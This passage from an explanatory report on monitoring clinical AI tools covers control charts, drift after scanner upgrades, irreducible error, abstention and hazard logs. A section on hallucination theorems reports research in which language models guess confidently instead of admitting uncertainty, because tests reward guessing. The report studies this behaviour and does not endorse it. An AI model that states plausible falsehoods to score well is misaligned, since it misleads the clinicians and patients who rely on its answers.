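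Monthly limits are slow to detect small changes. If the disagreement rate rose from 3% to 5% in a department with 100 cases a month, the chart would take about 16 months on average to raise an alarm. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses across months. The department could subtract 4 from each month's number of disagreements, add the result to a running total and reset the total to zero whenever it became negative. At the old rate of 3%, the total would stay close to zero. At 5%, it would grow by about one a month, and an alarm set at 10 would go off after about ten months, with no more false alarms than the monthly limit.

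A chart also may not reveal a problem that barely changes the figure it plots. In the running example, the three-standard-deviation limits for the flag rate in 1,000 scans are about 10.3% and 16.7%. If the number of missed bleeds doubled from 10 to 20, the flag rate would fall from 13.5% to 12.5%, well within the limits. The disagreement rate might reveal the change, but only if radiologists found the additional bleeds themselves.

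### Why high acceptance can be a bad sign

Hospitals often track how frequently clinicians accept a tool's output, because software can calculate this automatically. But the acceptance rate depends on both how often the tool is wrong and how often clinicians notice the errors. The table shows three situations with 1,000 scans each. For simplicity, it assumes that clinicians never overrule a correct output.

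| Situation | Tool's errors | Errors caught | Acceptance rate | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 55 | 33 | 96.7% | 22 |
| Excellent tool, same level of checking | 5 | 3 | 99.7% | 2 |
| Original tool, users who rarely check | 55 | 3 | 99.7% | 52 |

Acceptance is 99.7% in both of the last two rows, but 2 errors remain in one and 52 in the other. A manager who saw acceptance rise from 96.7% to 99.7% could not tell whether the tool had improved or the clinicians had stopped checking.

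Logs of how people use the tool can help to explain the rise. Suppose the median time that radiologists spend on an unflagged head scan falls from five minutes to three over a year. They may have become faster, or they may have started to rely on the absence of a flag. If reading times have not changed for scans that the tool doesn't process, such as children's, greater reliance on the tool is the more likely explanation. Even then, the log can overstate reading time, because it records how long the images were open, including any time the radiologist spent on other things, such as a phone call.

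Averages can also hide differences between users. If radiologists overrule 5% of outputs on average, but one of them has overruled none of the last 200, that would happen by chance less than once in 25,000 times if their cases were similar. The radiologist may have had unusually easy scans, so the next step is to have someone else read a sample of them.

Checking which patients a tool is used on is easier, because the software that compares each scan with the tool's intended use can also count the cases outside it. A hospital should also count eligible patients whose clinicians never open the output, because even an accurate tool can't help if nobody consults it.

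The Montreal figures show that clinicians may consult far fewer results than a platform produces. The platform analyses eligible studies automatically, and it processed about 260 a month during the summer of 2026. Over six months, the number of procedures in which clinicians consulted a result rose from about 50 to 110 a month. If the number stayed near 110, they did so in fewer than half of the procedures analysed. The hospital had 25 users, 80% of whom remained active.

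Clinicians at the same hospital can also rate any output. Over 13 weeks, they gave 638 ratings, which covered only 14.9% of the models' reports. Of these ratings, 498 (78%) were positive, but the approval rate across all reports could be anywhere from 12% to 97%, depending on what clinicians thought of the unrated ones. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* acknowledges that clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than others, so agreement rates are biased estimates of accuracy.

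The reasons for the 140 negative ratings are more useful than the overall approval rate. Clinicians cited a missed finding in 41 cases, a disagreement over a measurement in 33, unclear or wordy text in 24, the wrong images or the wrong side of the body in 19, slow results in 14, and other reasons in 9. More than a quarter of the complaints were therefore about wording or speed rather than whether the diagnosis was right. Weekly approval improved over the period, but without a constant mix of rated cases, this does not prove that the models improved.

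### Shadow mode and the pneumothorax audit

A hospital can learn most about a tool before clinicians see its outputs. During this stage, called shadow mode, the tool can't influence radiologists' reports. The College describes a two-phase audit of software that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. The hospital audits the software in shadow mode and again after it goes live.

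In the simple version, reviewers look at the image and report for every chest X-ray that the software flagged and decide whether the flag was right. The share of flags that were right is the positive predictive value. For correct flags, reviewers also check whether emergency doctors had recognised the pneumothorax before the radiologist's report arrived. This version takes little time but can't measure sensitivity, because reviewers don't check the X-rays that the software didn't flag.

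The more thorough version uses software to search all the reports for mentions of pneumothorax, excluding phrases such as "no pneumothorax". It compares these reports with the tool's outputs and sends every disagreement to an expert radiologist. Hospitals without search software can review a smaller number of reports by hand.

This version also gives the *enhanced detection rate*, which estimates how much the tool could add to the radiologists' own findings:

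enhanced detection rate = extra cases found by the AI / all confirmed cases

Suppose a hospital audits 2,000 X-rays in shadow mode. The radiologists' reports correctly identify 92 cases of pneumothorax, 80 of which the tool also flags. The tool flags another 28 X-rays, and expert review confirms a pneumothorax in eight of them. The enhanced detection rate is 8 out of 100 cases, or 8%.

Expert review also raises the tool's positive predictive value from 74% to 81%, because the eight extra cases no longer count as false alarms. As in the Stockholm study, the audit can't find cases that both the radiologists and the tool missed. Five such cases would lower the enhanced detection rate slightly, to 7.6%, and the tool's sensitivity from 88% to 84%.

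An enhanced detection rate of 8% is the most this tool could have added in the audited cases. To reach that rate, radiologists would have to accept all eight correct flags, and some of the 20 false ones might mislead them. Shadow mode can't measure how radiologists respond to either kind of flag, so the College recommends repeating the audit once the tool is live to check whether radiologists and emergency doctors detect more cases than before.

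Once the tool is live, radiologists see its flags before they finish their reports, so disagreement between the tool and the reports has a different meaning. In shadow mode, they disagreed on 40 of the 2,000 X-rays, or 2%. If radiologists accept all eight correct flags once the tool is live, the rate falls to 1.6% without any change in the software. It would fall further if they also accepted false flags. A control limit based on the shadow-mode rate would therefore be too high, and the hospital should calculate a new baseline after the tool goes live.

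The College considers full expert review unnecessary for detecting drift, as long as the hospital uses the same method each time. A consistent method can reveal a change even if it estimates sensitivity poorly. But if radiologists gradually become more willing to accept false flags, they will disagree with the AI less often and its accuracy will appear to improve. Occasional blind readings of a random sample would guard against this.

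### When an update changes the output

Some changes are large enough to show up on any control chart. The College describes a breast-screening tool whose *recall rate*, the share of women it would call back for further tests, tripled after a routine software upgrade to the mammography machines. The tool was sensitive to the new contrast and image processing. It flagged nearly 50% of studies, which risked overwhelming the clinic with false alarms. Once the tool had a new threshold for the upgraded software, its recall rate returned to what clinicians expected.

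In the study behind this case, researchers ran the tool on archived mammograms from 55,916 screening visits in Scotland, so none of its recalls reached a clinic. With the maker's standard threshold, the tool would have recalled 47.7% of women over the whole period. Most of that period came before the upgrades, so they did not cause the figure of nearly 50%. Nobody had previously evaluated the tool on images from this model of machine.

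The effect of the upgrade became clear when the maker set a first local threshold. The tool's monthly recall rate was then 8% to 13% with the old machine software and 24% to 39% with the new version. Four machines were upgraded on different dates, and the rate on each jumped when it was upgraded. The tool had not changed, and the recall rate of the radiologists who read the images first stayed below 8% throughout.

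The maker then set separate thresholds for the two versions of the machine software. The researchers tested these thresholds on 45,444 visits not used in the calibration, at which screening had found 303 cancers.

| | Share of women recalled | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool with standard threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Tool with separate thresholds | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

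The new thresholds avoided about 16,000 recalls, but the tool no longer flagged 21 of the cancers. It would still have recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader. Recalibration also required data from over 16,000 visits, more than many hospitals could collect quickly.

Detecting the problem takes much less data. Suppose the usual recall rate is 10% and each machine takes 200 mammograms a week. The upper limit for one machine is 16.4%, so a jump to 24% would almost certainly trigger an alarm in the first week, before anyone knew which women had cancer. Combining the four machines in one chart would hide much of the change. If only one had received the upgrade, the overall rate would be 13.5%, barely above the limit of 13.2%.

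Routine differences in how staff take an image can also affect how it is read. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven factors, including the machine version, the X-ray exposure and the force used to compress the breast. These factors affected both AI and radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*. Human readers' results stayed stable in Scotland, but they may not always do so when the images change.

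An update to the diagnostic tool itself can be harder to detect, as in the College's lung-nodule case, described earlier. If the new version finds more nodules in some patients and fewer in others, a chart of the monthly average count may look normal. Comparing the two versions' results on each scan reveals these differences without a reference standard, although it can't show which version is right.

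Hospitals can make the same comparison before an update goes live by keeping a fixed set of local scans and running both versions on them. The PACS-AI team found that different versions of PyTorch, the software library that runs its models, processed images differently and gave inconsistent results. It now supplies each model with 10 test exams so hospitals can check that their installation reproduces the expected outputs. Ten exams are enough to catch a fault that affects most scans, but if an update altered the output on 5% of scans, a set of 10 would miss the change 60% of the time. A hospital would need 59 scans for a 95% chance of including at least one affected scan.

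### How much monitoring takes place

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many hospitals monitor their tools in these ways. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that re-evaluation is rarely funded and even more rarely required, but it gives no figures.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal system for continued clinician oversight after launch. Yesil does not name the review and treats the missing descriptions as proof that oversight was absent, although some projects may have had a system that their papers left out. The sample is also small, so even if the 12 were selected at random and none had such a system,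 up to about one in five deployments elsewhere could have one.

There is also little research on monitoring methods. Andersen and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2023 and found 39 sources that described how to monitor clinical AI in enough detail to include. Only nine indicated that anyone had tested or used the methods in clinical practice. A third of the sources were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The researchers found one guideline, which gave limited advice on specific measures and statistics. Most sources recommended familiar measures such as sensitivity and predictive values, but usually gave little explanation for the choice.

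These counts predate the College's 2026 guidance, and interest was growing quickly, with almost four times as many sources from 2023 as from 2019. But a more recent review of reviews, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, still calls for evidence on which measures should trigger action and how hospitals should audit a tool when the correct answers needed to check it are late or scarce. The College lets each department decide how often to audit, how many cases to check and where to set alarm limits, in proportion to clinical risk.

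Regulators have also started to look at how suppliers monitor their products. In August 2026, Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration announced compliance action against suppliers of some AI scribes after a year-long review. According to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), the problems included inadequate monitoring and products that had expanded beyond their original purpose. A hospital that relies on its supplier to detect drift should therefore ask to see the supplier's monitoring plan and recent results. The College's list of questions for suppliers includes how they watch for declining performance, whether they retest the product after updates, and whether they share incidents reported by other hospitals.

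## Why misjudgments cannot be eliminated

Recalibration can repair a tool after a scanner upgrade, but some misjudgments will remain whatever a hospital does. More precisely, for realistic diagnostic tasks, no tool, monitor or reviewer, alone or combined, can bring the long-run error rate to zero while still answering every case. The claim is about the long-run rate because even a poor tool can read ten scans in a row correctly, and it specifies answering every case because a tool that never answers makes no errors.

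Suppose two patients, one with a bleed and one without, have the same images, history and test results. Any fixed rule gives both the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Choosing at random doesn't prevent such errors, and neither does adding a second reviewer who sees the same data. If such pairs keep occurring, the error rate cannot be zero. There are also limits to what a hospital can achieve by finding a better judge of the truth, recognising unfamiliar patients, passing on doubtful cases or adding more checks.

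### Sick and healthy patients who look the same

Suppose a tool reduces each scan to a score, and half of all patients are sick. Scores are normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 0 among healthy patients and 2 among sick patients. The two bell curves cross at a score of 1, so the rule that makes the fewest errors is to call everyone above 1 sick. This rule still misjudges the 15.9% of healthy patients who score above 1 and the 15.9% of sick patients who score below 1.

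No cleverer use of the score can beat this. Of the patients who score 1.5, 73% are sick. Calling them all sick is wrong for the other 27%, and any other answer is wrong more often. If p is the probability of disease given everything known about a patient, then:

lowest possible error rate = average over all patients of the smaller of p and 1 − p

Statisticians call this the *Bayes error* or *irreducible error*. It is zero only if the available data settle the diagnosis for every patient.

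Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False alarms among the healthy | All patients misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.36 | 95% | 36% | 21% |
| −0.33 | 99% | 63% | 32% |
| −1.09 | 99.9% | 86% | 43% |

The tool in the running example does better, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If its scores also followed two normal curves, their means would be about 2.9 standard deviations apart. For every 1,000 scans, raising the tool's sensitivity to 99% would catch nine more bleeds but increase false alarms from 45 to about 247.

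The threshold that produces the fewest errors is often not the one that does the least harm to patients. If only 10% of patients in the two-curve example are sick, errors are fewest at a threshold of 2.1, where the tool misjudges 7% of patients but misses more than half of the sick ones. If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold that does the least harm is again 1, where the tool misjudges 15.9% of patients.

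Some sick and healthy patients almost certainly look the same. A bleed can be too small for the scanner to resolve, and calcium deposits and some tumours look bright on CT, as bleeds do. Fang and colleagues found such look-alikes among the scans on which Stanford's monitoring networks disagreed with the bleed detector. The size of the irreducible error is much less certain. Overlapping scores show only that this tool fails to separate the patients, and a better tool might find a difference in the same images. The irreducible error is at most the error rate of the best available reader, and it could be far lower.

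### When experts disagree about the answer

The reference standard often depends on experts, who don't always agree. In the Stockholm study, the first reader, usually a trainee, missed 24 of the 176 bleeds. The second reader found 16 of those, so the two disagreed on at least 9% of the bleeds. In the Scottish mammography data, the first reader flagged 261 of the 303 cancers found by screening, so someone else must have caught the other 42, or 14%.

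If two readers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Two readers who disagree on 10% of scans therefore have an average error rate of at least 5%, and it is higher if they are both wrong on some other scans.

An imperfect reference standard makes even a perfect tool appear to make errors. Suppose the standard misses 5 of the 100 bleeds in the running example and reports a bleed on 10 of the 900 clear scans. A tool that gets all 1,000 scans right would then be scored as making 15 errors. The standard lists 105 bleeds and the tool flags 95 of them, so its measured sensitivity would be 90%, the same as the ordinary tool's in the example, while a tool that made the same errors as the standard would score 100%.

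Better reporting removes some of the disagreement. González and colleagues cite research in which free-text radiology reports were highly subjective and often varied with the radiologist's career path. They recommend templates with fixed fields. These would make reports easier to compare, but two radiologists could still interpret a doubtful image differently.

Flaws in the standard produce misjudgments even when the tool is right about every patient. Because of these flaws, nobody could confirm an error rate of zero, but they don't show that the tool must be wrong about anyone.

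### The limits of recognising new kinds of input

Future patients will differ from past ones, and a detector that recognised every unfamiliar scan could hold those cases back. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined when training can produce such a detector. They call detection *learnable* if some training method, trained only on familiar scans, comes as close as desired to the lowest error its family of rules allows as the number of scans grows. The same method must do this in every situation under consideration.

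The paper's first impossibility theorem shows that if all situations are possible, including those in which a scan could be either familiar or new, detection is not learnable for any family that contains at least two different ways of dividing scans into familiar and new. Suppose one type of scan makes up 10% of familiar scans and 40% of new ones. If 5% of next year's scans are new, familiar scans of this type will make up 9.5% of all scans and new scans of this type 2%, so the detector should accept the type. If half are new, the figures are 5% and 20%, so the detector should issue a warning. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can choose correctly in both.

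The second theorem considers only situations in which familiar and new scans never overlap. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- For every possible scan, the family contains a rule that would call it new.
- The family has limited flexibility, in the technical sense of a finite VC dimension, as most neural networks do.
- There is no limit to how many different scans a rule can accept as familiar.

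Technically, the third condition does not apply to digital images, because a fixed number of pixels and grey levels allows only finitely many images. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. But for a single CT slice of 512 × 512 pixels with 4,096 grey levels, that number has about 947,000 digits, so the result is of little practical help to a hospital with a few thousand scans.

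Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a lack of overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no restriction on the rules and no fixed limit on the amount of training data, because any finite set of scans fits infinitely many descriptions of what is familiar. Detection becomes learnable, however, if unfamiliar scans always lie at least a known distance from familiar ones. The detector can then accept only scans within that distance of a training scan. Smoothness assumptions about how the scans are distributed can also be enough.

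A knee X-ray sent to a head CT tool probably meets the distance condition. Head scans from a slightly different scanner may not, because their difference from the old scans can be arbitrarily small. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may work well because real data often have such helpful properties. The theorems rule out a detector with a universal guarantee, but a hospital may still find one that works for the changes it expects. The tool may also read an unfamiliar scan correctly, so a detector's failure to flag the scan is not in itself a misjudgment.

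### What abstention costs

A tool can avoid errors by declining to answer in doubtful cases. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026), a theoretical paper on language models, notes that a model can trivially avoid false answers by abstaining on every input. It is harder to avoid errors while still answering many questions.

Chow worked out the best way to make this exchange in 1970, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of c, where c is less than a half. The tool should answer "sick" if the probability of disease is above 1 − c, answer "healthy" if it is below c, and otherwise abstain. With c = 0.2, it answers only when one of the two answers has a probability above 80%. The table applies the rule to 1,000 patients from the two-curve example,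 half of them sick.

| Cost of abstaining | Unanswered | Errors | Errors avoided per 100 further abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 159 | – |
| 0.2 | 334 | 45 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 521 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 675 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 902 | 0.5 | 3 |

The first abstentions remove many errors, while later ones mostly withhold correct answers. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns in Chow's analysis. In this example, the two curves overlap at every score, so errors disappear only when the tool abstains in every case.

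When the tool abstains, someone still has to judge the patient. At c = 0.2, the tool would have misjudged 113 of the 334 patients on whom it abstains, or 34%. A doctor who knew only the score could do no better, and the total would return to 159 errors. Abstaining therefore lowers the combined error rate only if the doctor has better information or makes better use of it, for instance by examining the patient or ordering another scan.

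The rule also requires accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known, which they usually aren't in real problems, and cites work in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off. At c = 0.2, the rule should allow an answer only if its chance of being wrong is at most 20%. If a tool assigns 90% confidence to a group of outputs but only 75% are right, it will answer all of them even though 25% are wrong.

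### Checks that fail on the same cases

A hospital that relies on several imperfect checks to catch nearly everything can multiply their miss rates only if the failures are independent. Suppose a tool misses 10% of bleeds, a monitor fails to warn about 20% and a radiologist misses 15%. If these failures are independent, all three miss 10% × 20% × 15% = 0.3% of bleeds, or three in 1,000.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 bleeds are hard to see. In the table, every check keeps its average rate but performs worse on the hard bleeds.

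| | 100 hard bleeds | 900 easy bleeds | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misses | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Monitor gives no warning | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Radiologist misses | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| All three fail | 21.5 bleeds | 0.7 bleeds | 22 bleeds |

The three checks together miss 22 bleeds, seven times as many as the multiplication predicts, and almost all of them are hard ones. For two checks with failure rates a and b, the general formula is:

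share missed by both = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Here r is the correlation between their failures. With failure rates of 10% and 20%, a correlation of 0.3 raises the rate at which both fail from 2% to 5.6%.

The Stockholm results show this pattern in practice. The best tool missed about 10% of all bleeds, so if its errors were independent of the first reader's, it would be expected to miss two or three of the 24 bleeds that reader missed. It missed seven, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Stanford's five monitoring networks also all made 138 of the same errors as the bleed detector.

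Another check of the same kind mostly catches the easy errors that earlier checks already catch. A check that uses different evidence, such as a physical examination or a later scan, helps more, but it can still fail when the disease has left no trace in that evidence either. Hospitals should therefore count the confirmed cases that every check missed, instead of calculating the rate of joint failures from each check's separate failure rate.

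### What the hallucination theorems prove

Language models can also state plausible falsehoods, known as *hallucinations*. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that some models must hallucinate at some minimum rate, even if their training text contains no errors. The theorem concerns *pretrained* models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to be truthful or helpful. It applies to arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch.

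The proof relies on an old statistical method for estimating how much a sample has left out. If 200 of 1,000 facts in the training text appear only once, the chance that the next fact is new is about 20%. A calibrated model gives new statements about the same total probability. It cannot tell which of them are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so most of that 20% goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%, the simplest version of the theorem gives:

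hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The result assumes that, on average, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without a further assumption about probabilities, a more general form of the bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually rules nothing out.

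The formula is also less useful for facts with few false alternatives. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points, and the bound is uninformative. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) largely solves this problem and extends the theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Its version subtracts only about half a point for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear once among ten million training examples, the hallucination rate is at least 15%, minus any miscalibration.

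"Why Language Models Hallucinate" connects hallucination to a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. If a model is well calibrated and there are far more possible errors than valid statements, its error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when judging statements. Under these conditions, a model that misjudges 10% of statements would generate errors at least about 20% of the time. Some of these errors are avoidable. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly.

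The theorems leave a good deal open:

- **Further training.** Training after the first stage can reduce hallucination at the cost of calibration.
- **Other facts.** There is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic or facts that appear many times in its training text.
- **Supplied sources.** Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason why a model must invent facts when it works from a document, because a check against the document could filter them out.
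- **Abstention.** A system that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise says "I don't know" need never hallucinate.

The point about supplied sources matters most in hospitals, where language models often summarise patients' records. A patient's allergy may appear nowhere in the training text, but it should be in the record, so the theorems don't make errors about it in the summary unavoidable. If the record is ambiguous or mistaken, the summary may still mislead the doctor, for the same reason that an ambiguous scan can.

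*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's post about this research, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. The claim about diagnostic tools makes the same distinction.

In practice, models often guess instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace part of the problem to tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They gave four leading models from 2025 4,326 factual questions. In one condition, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a test that counts only correct answers would discourage this method.

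The researchers then applied Chow's rule by stating in each question how much credit a model would get for abstaining. If abstaining earns 90% of the credit for a right answer, guessing improves the expected score only above 90% confidence. The incentive is the same if abstaining earns nothing, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. On that scale, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check when the equivalent penalty was three or nine points, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The questions tested general knowledge, so the results don't show how often the models would guess about patients.

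### Rare errors, better tests and avoidable mistakes

It is difficult to show that a tool's errors are too rare to matter. If a tool made one error in 100,000 scans, a hospital that performs 50,000 a year would see one every two years on average, and might reasonably focus on other risks. But to be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than that, the hospital would need about 300,000 scans in a row without an error. That would take six years, and the maker would probably update the tool in the meantime.

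González and colleagues accept that any model will sometimes fail but argue that failures pose no risk as long as the system reports its uncertainty about potentially faulty outputs. This is true only if the system flags the error and someone acts on the warning, so silent failures remain a risk.

Irreducible error depends on the information available, so better tests can shrink it by separating patients who now look alike. In the two-curve example, adding a second test that is equally good and varies independently of the first within each group reduces the lowest error rate from 15.9% to 7.9%. A third brings it to 4.2% and a fourth to 2.3%. The gains are smaller when tests tend to be wrong about the same patients. With a correlation of 0.5 between the first two, the rate falls only to 12.4%. More tests also take time, and some expose patients to radiation. Even with more tests, some predictions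 will stay uncertain. The outcome a sepsis score predicts, for example, may depend on treatment the patient has not yet received.

The fact that errors cannot be eliminated also does not establish how low the error rate can go or whether today's rate is acceptable. A vendor could use it to excuse errors that a better product would avoid. In Stockholm, the tools' sensitivity ranged from 61% to 90%, and the weakest tool missed at least 50 bleeds that the best one flagged. Those bleeds were visible in the images, so neither irreducible error nor any of the theorems can explain those misses.

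## Planning in advance for wrong outputs

Every tool makes some errors, so before a hospital starts using one, it should decide which errors it will accept and what staff will do about the rest. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place. Device makers and the English health service have written standards for managing this risk, and a hospital can base its own plan on those standards.

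### Hazards, safeguards and what remains

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Under the standard, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The device's maker lists the hazards (possible sources of harm) and traces what could cause each one. The maker then estimates the risk, adds safeguards, checks whether these create new risks, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

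The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two further standards for health IT systems, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use them. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) compares both with ISO 14971.

| | ISO 14971 | DCB0129 | DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | Maker of a medical device | Maker of a health IT system | Hospital or other care organisation |
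| Whose safety it covers | Patients, users and others | Patients | Patients |
| What the hospital can see | Residual risks, in the instructions, manual or label | The maker's clinical safety case report | Its own assessment |
| Clinical input | A suitable professional on the team | A clinical safety officer | A clinical safety officer |

The maker accepts the residual risk of its product, and the hospital accepts the risk of using that product with its own staff, patients and other software. The maker leaves some safeguards to the hospital. For example, an "adults only" label protects children only if the hospital keeps their scans away from the tool or makes sure staff know that the tool will not sort them. DCB0129 requires the maker to tell the hospital about these safeguards, and Shahidipour advises hospitals to ask for a list of them and for the safety case report.

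According to Shahidipour, the English standards apply to medical-device software that forms part of a health IT system but not to standalone software. They probably cover a tool that reorders the radiologists' reading list, but may not cover one that shows its results on a separate screen.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations only have to "have regard to" the current versions of these standards, which date from 2018, although Shahidipour calls them mandatory. Changes to the law now allow future versions to be binding, including on IT suppliers. Focus groups for the review found that the standards lacked rules on AI and needed stronger rules on monitoring after launch. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

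### A hazard log for the paediatric case

A good case for trying this method is the Royal College of Radiologists' example, described earlier, of a child with a brain bleed who waited several hours because the triage tool covered only adults. The Royal College introduces the case as hypothetical but also calls it an "anonymised clinical example", so it doesn't show how often such delays occur. The danger is real, though, as the Royal College reports that in 2022 the American College of Radiology warned the public about an AI tool that had failed to detect a brain bleed in a child.

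In the College's case, children's and adults' scans were on the same reading list, and staff didn't know the tool's limits. The department kept the tool, which was useful for adults, but changed its system to put every child's head scan at the top of the list, whether or not it looked abnormal.

Under the NHS standards, the place to record such a problem is a *hazard log*. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, expects the log to follow each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with dated or numbered versions. An entry for this case might look like this:

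| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A child's scan with a bleed stays low in the queue |
| Causes | One list for all ages; staff believe the tool sorts every scan |
| Possible harm | Late treatment, leading to brain damage or death |
| Safeguards | Children's head scans go first; radiographers phone the radiologist about urgent findings |
| Remaining risk | Scans with a wrong or missing age; longer waits for adults |
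| Acceptance | Name, date and next review |

Suppose the hospital scans 300 children's heads a year and nine of the scans show a bleed. If the queue is long half the time and nobody phones, four or five of these children wait each year. After the change, a child's scan waits only if the age in the file is wrong or missing. If that affects one scan in 100, a child with a bleed will wait about once in 22 years. A delay would be as harmful as before but about 100 times less likely.

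The safeguard delays every adult scan in the queue, including those the tool has flagged, because the other 291 children's scans also go first. At ten minutes per scan, a department might well accept this delay. A children's hospital couldn't use the same rule, since nearly all its scans would go to the top.

### An owner and limits set in advance

The person in charge of monitoring should report regularly to the clinical director, according to the College. That person needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and both need the authority to hide the tool's outputs without waiting for a committee. If one company supplies the AI model and another the platform that runs it, the hospital should settle which of them keeps the logs and handles incidents.

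The owner has to know what counts as an incident. AHRQ advises hospitals to define an AI-related safety event and to add AI categories to their incident systems. A sensible definition would include the paediatric case, even though the software did what its maker intended.

If a measurement is worrying, the College suggests closer monitoring, extra sampling, or temporary suspension until someone has reviewed the problem. A hospital should write down the limits that would trigger each response before launch, because people are tempted to explain away the figures after a bad month. For the bleed detector in the running example, the limits might be as follows.

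| Measurement | Review within days | Suspend or go back at once |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible scans without a result | Above 6% in a week | Above 20% in a day |
| Share of scans flagged, usually 13.5% | Above 16.7% in 1,000 scans | Above 30% in 200 scans |
| Sensitivity in an expert-reviewed sample | Below 85% | Below 70% |
| Scans from patients the tool does not cover | Any scan the tool analysed | Any that staff cannot block the same day |
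| Results that differ after an update | Any that nobody can explain | Any that would change treatment |

These limits are examples. The 16.7% limit comes from the control chart described earlier, and the others depend on how much risk the hospital will accept.

The table doesn't include a single missed bleed because the tool misses 10 in every 1,000 scans when it works normally. But one child's scan left waiting for a flag that can never come is enough to act on, because it reveals a fault in the set-up that will affect every other child.

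### When suspension helps and when it does harm

Switching off a doubtful tool, even as a precaution, may do patients more harm than good. Suppose a head scan waits an average of 60 minutes to be read, and a flag cuts the wait to 10 minutes. Flags don't create extra reading time, so unflagged scans wait longer and the overall average stays at 60. The table assumes 45 false alarms per 1,000 scans whenever the tool is running.

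| State of the tool | Bleeds flagged, out of 100 | Average wait for all bleeds | Average wait for unflagged bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 90% sensitivity | 90 | 16 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Faulty, 60% sensitivity | 60 | 32 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Suspended | 0 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

Even the faulty tool halves the average wait for patients with a bleed. If a triage tool is used only to order the queue, it does more good than harm as long as it flags bleeds more often than clear scans. But if emergency doctors send patients home because no flag has appeared, the hospital would have to stop that practice or suspend the tool, because the faulty tool leaves 40 bleeds unflagged instead of 10. The limits for suspending a tool should therefore depend on how staff actually use its output.

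Other tools are easier to stop using. If software that measures lung nodules becomes unreliable, radiologists can measure the nodules themselves, which takes longer but doesn't delay urgent cases.

A suspended tool can keep running in shadow mode, so the hospital can check whether a repair has worked before clinicians see any results. Meanwhile, the reading list should show a notice such as "AI triage off since 14:00".

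Going back to an earlier version helps only if the new version caused the problem. It would not have helped with the Scottish mammography tool described earlier, because the tool was unchanged and the new software was on the X-ray machines. If an update caused the problem, the maker has to be willing to restore the old version, and the hospital needs a record of its threshold and settings. The purchase contract should cover both. The College's questions for suppliers cover how they announce updates and whether they support local testing afterwards. The plan should also state the conditions for using the tool again, such as passing a test on the hospital's fixed set of scans and running for two weeks in shadow mode without breaching the limits.

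### A route to diagnosis without the tool

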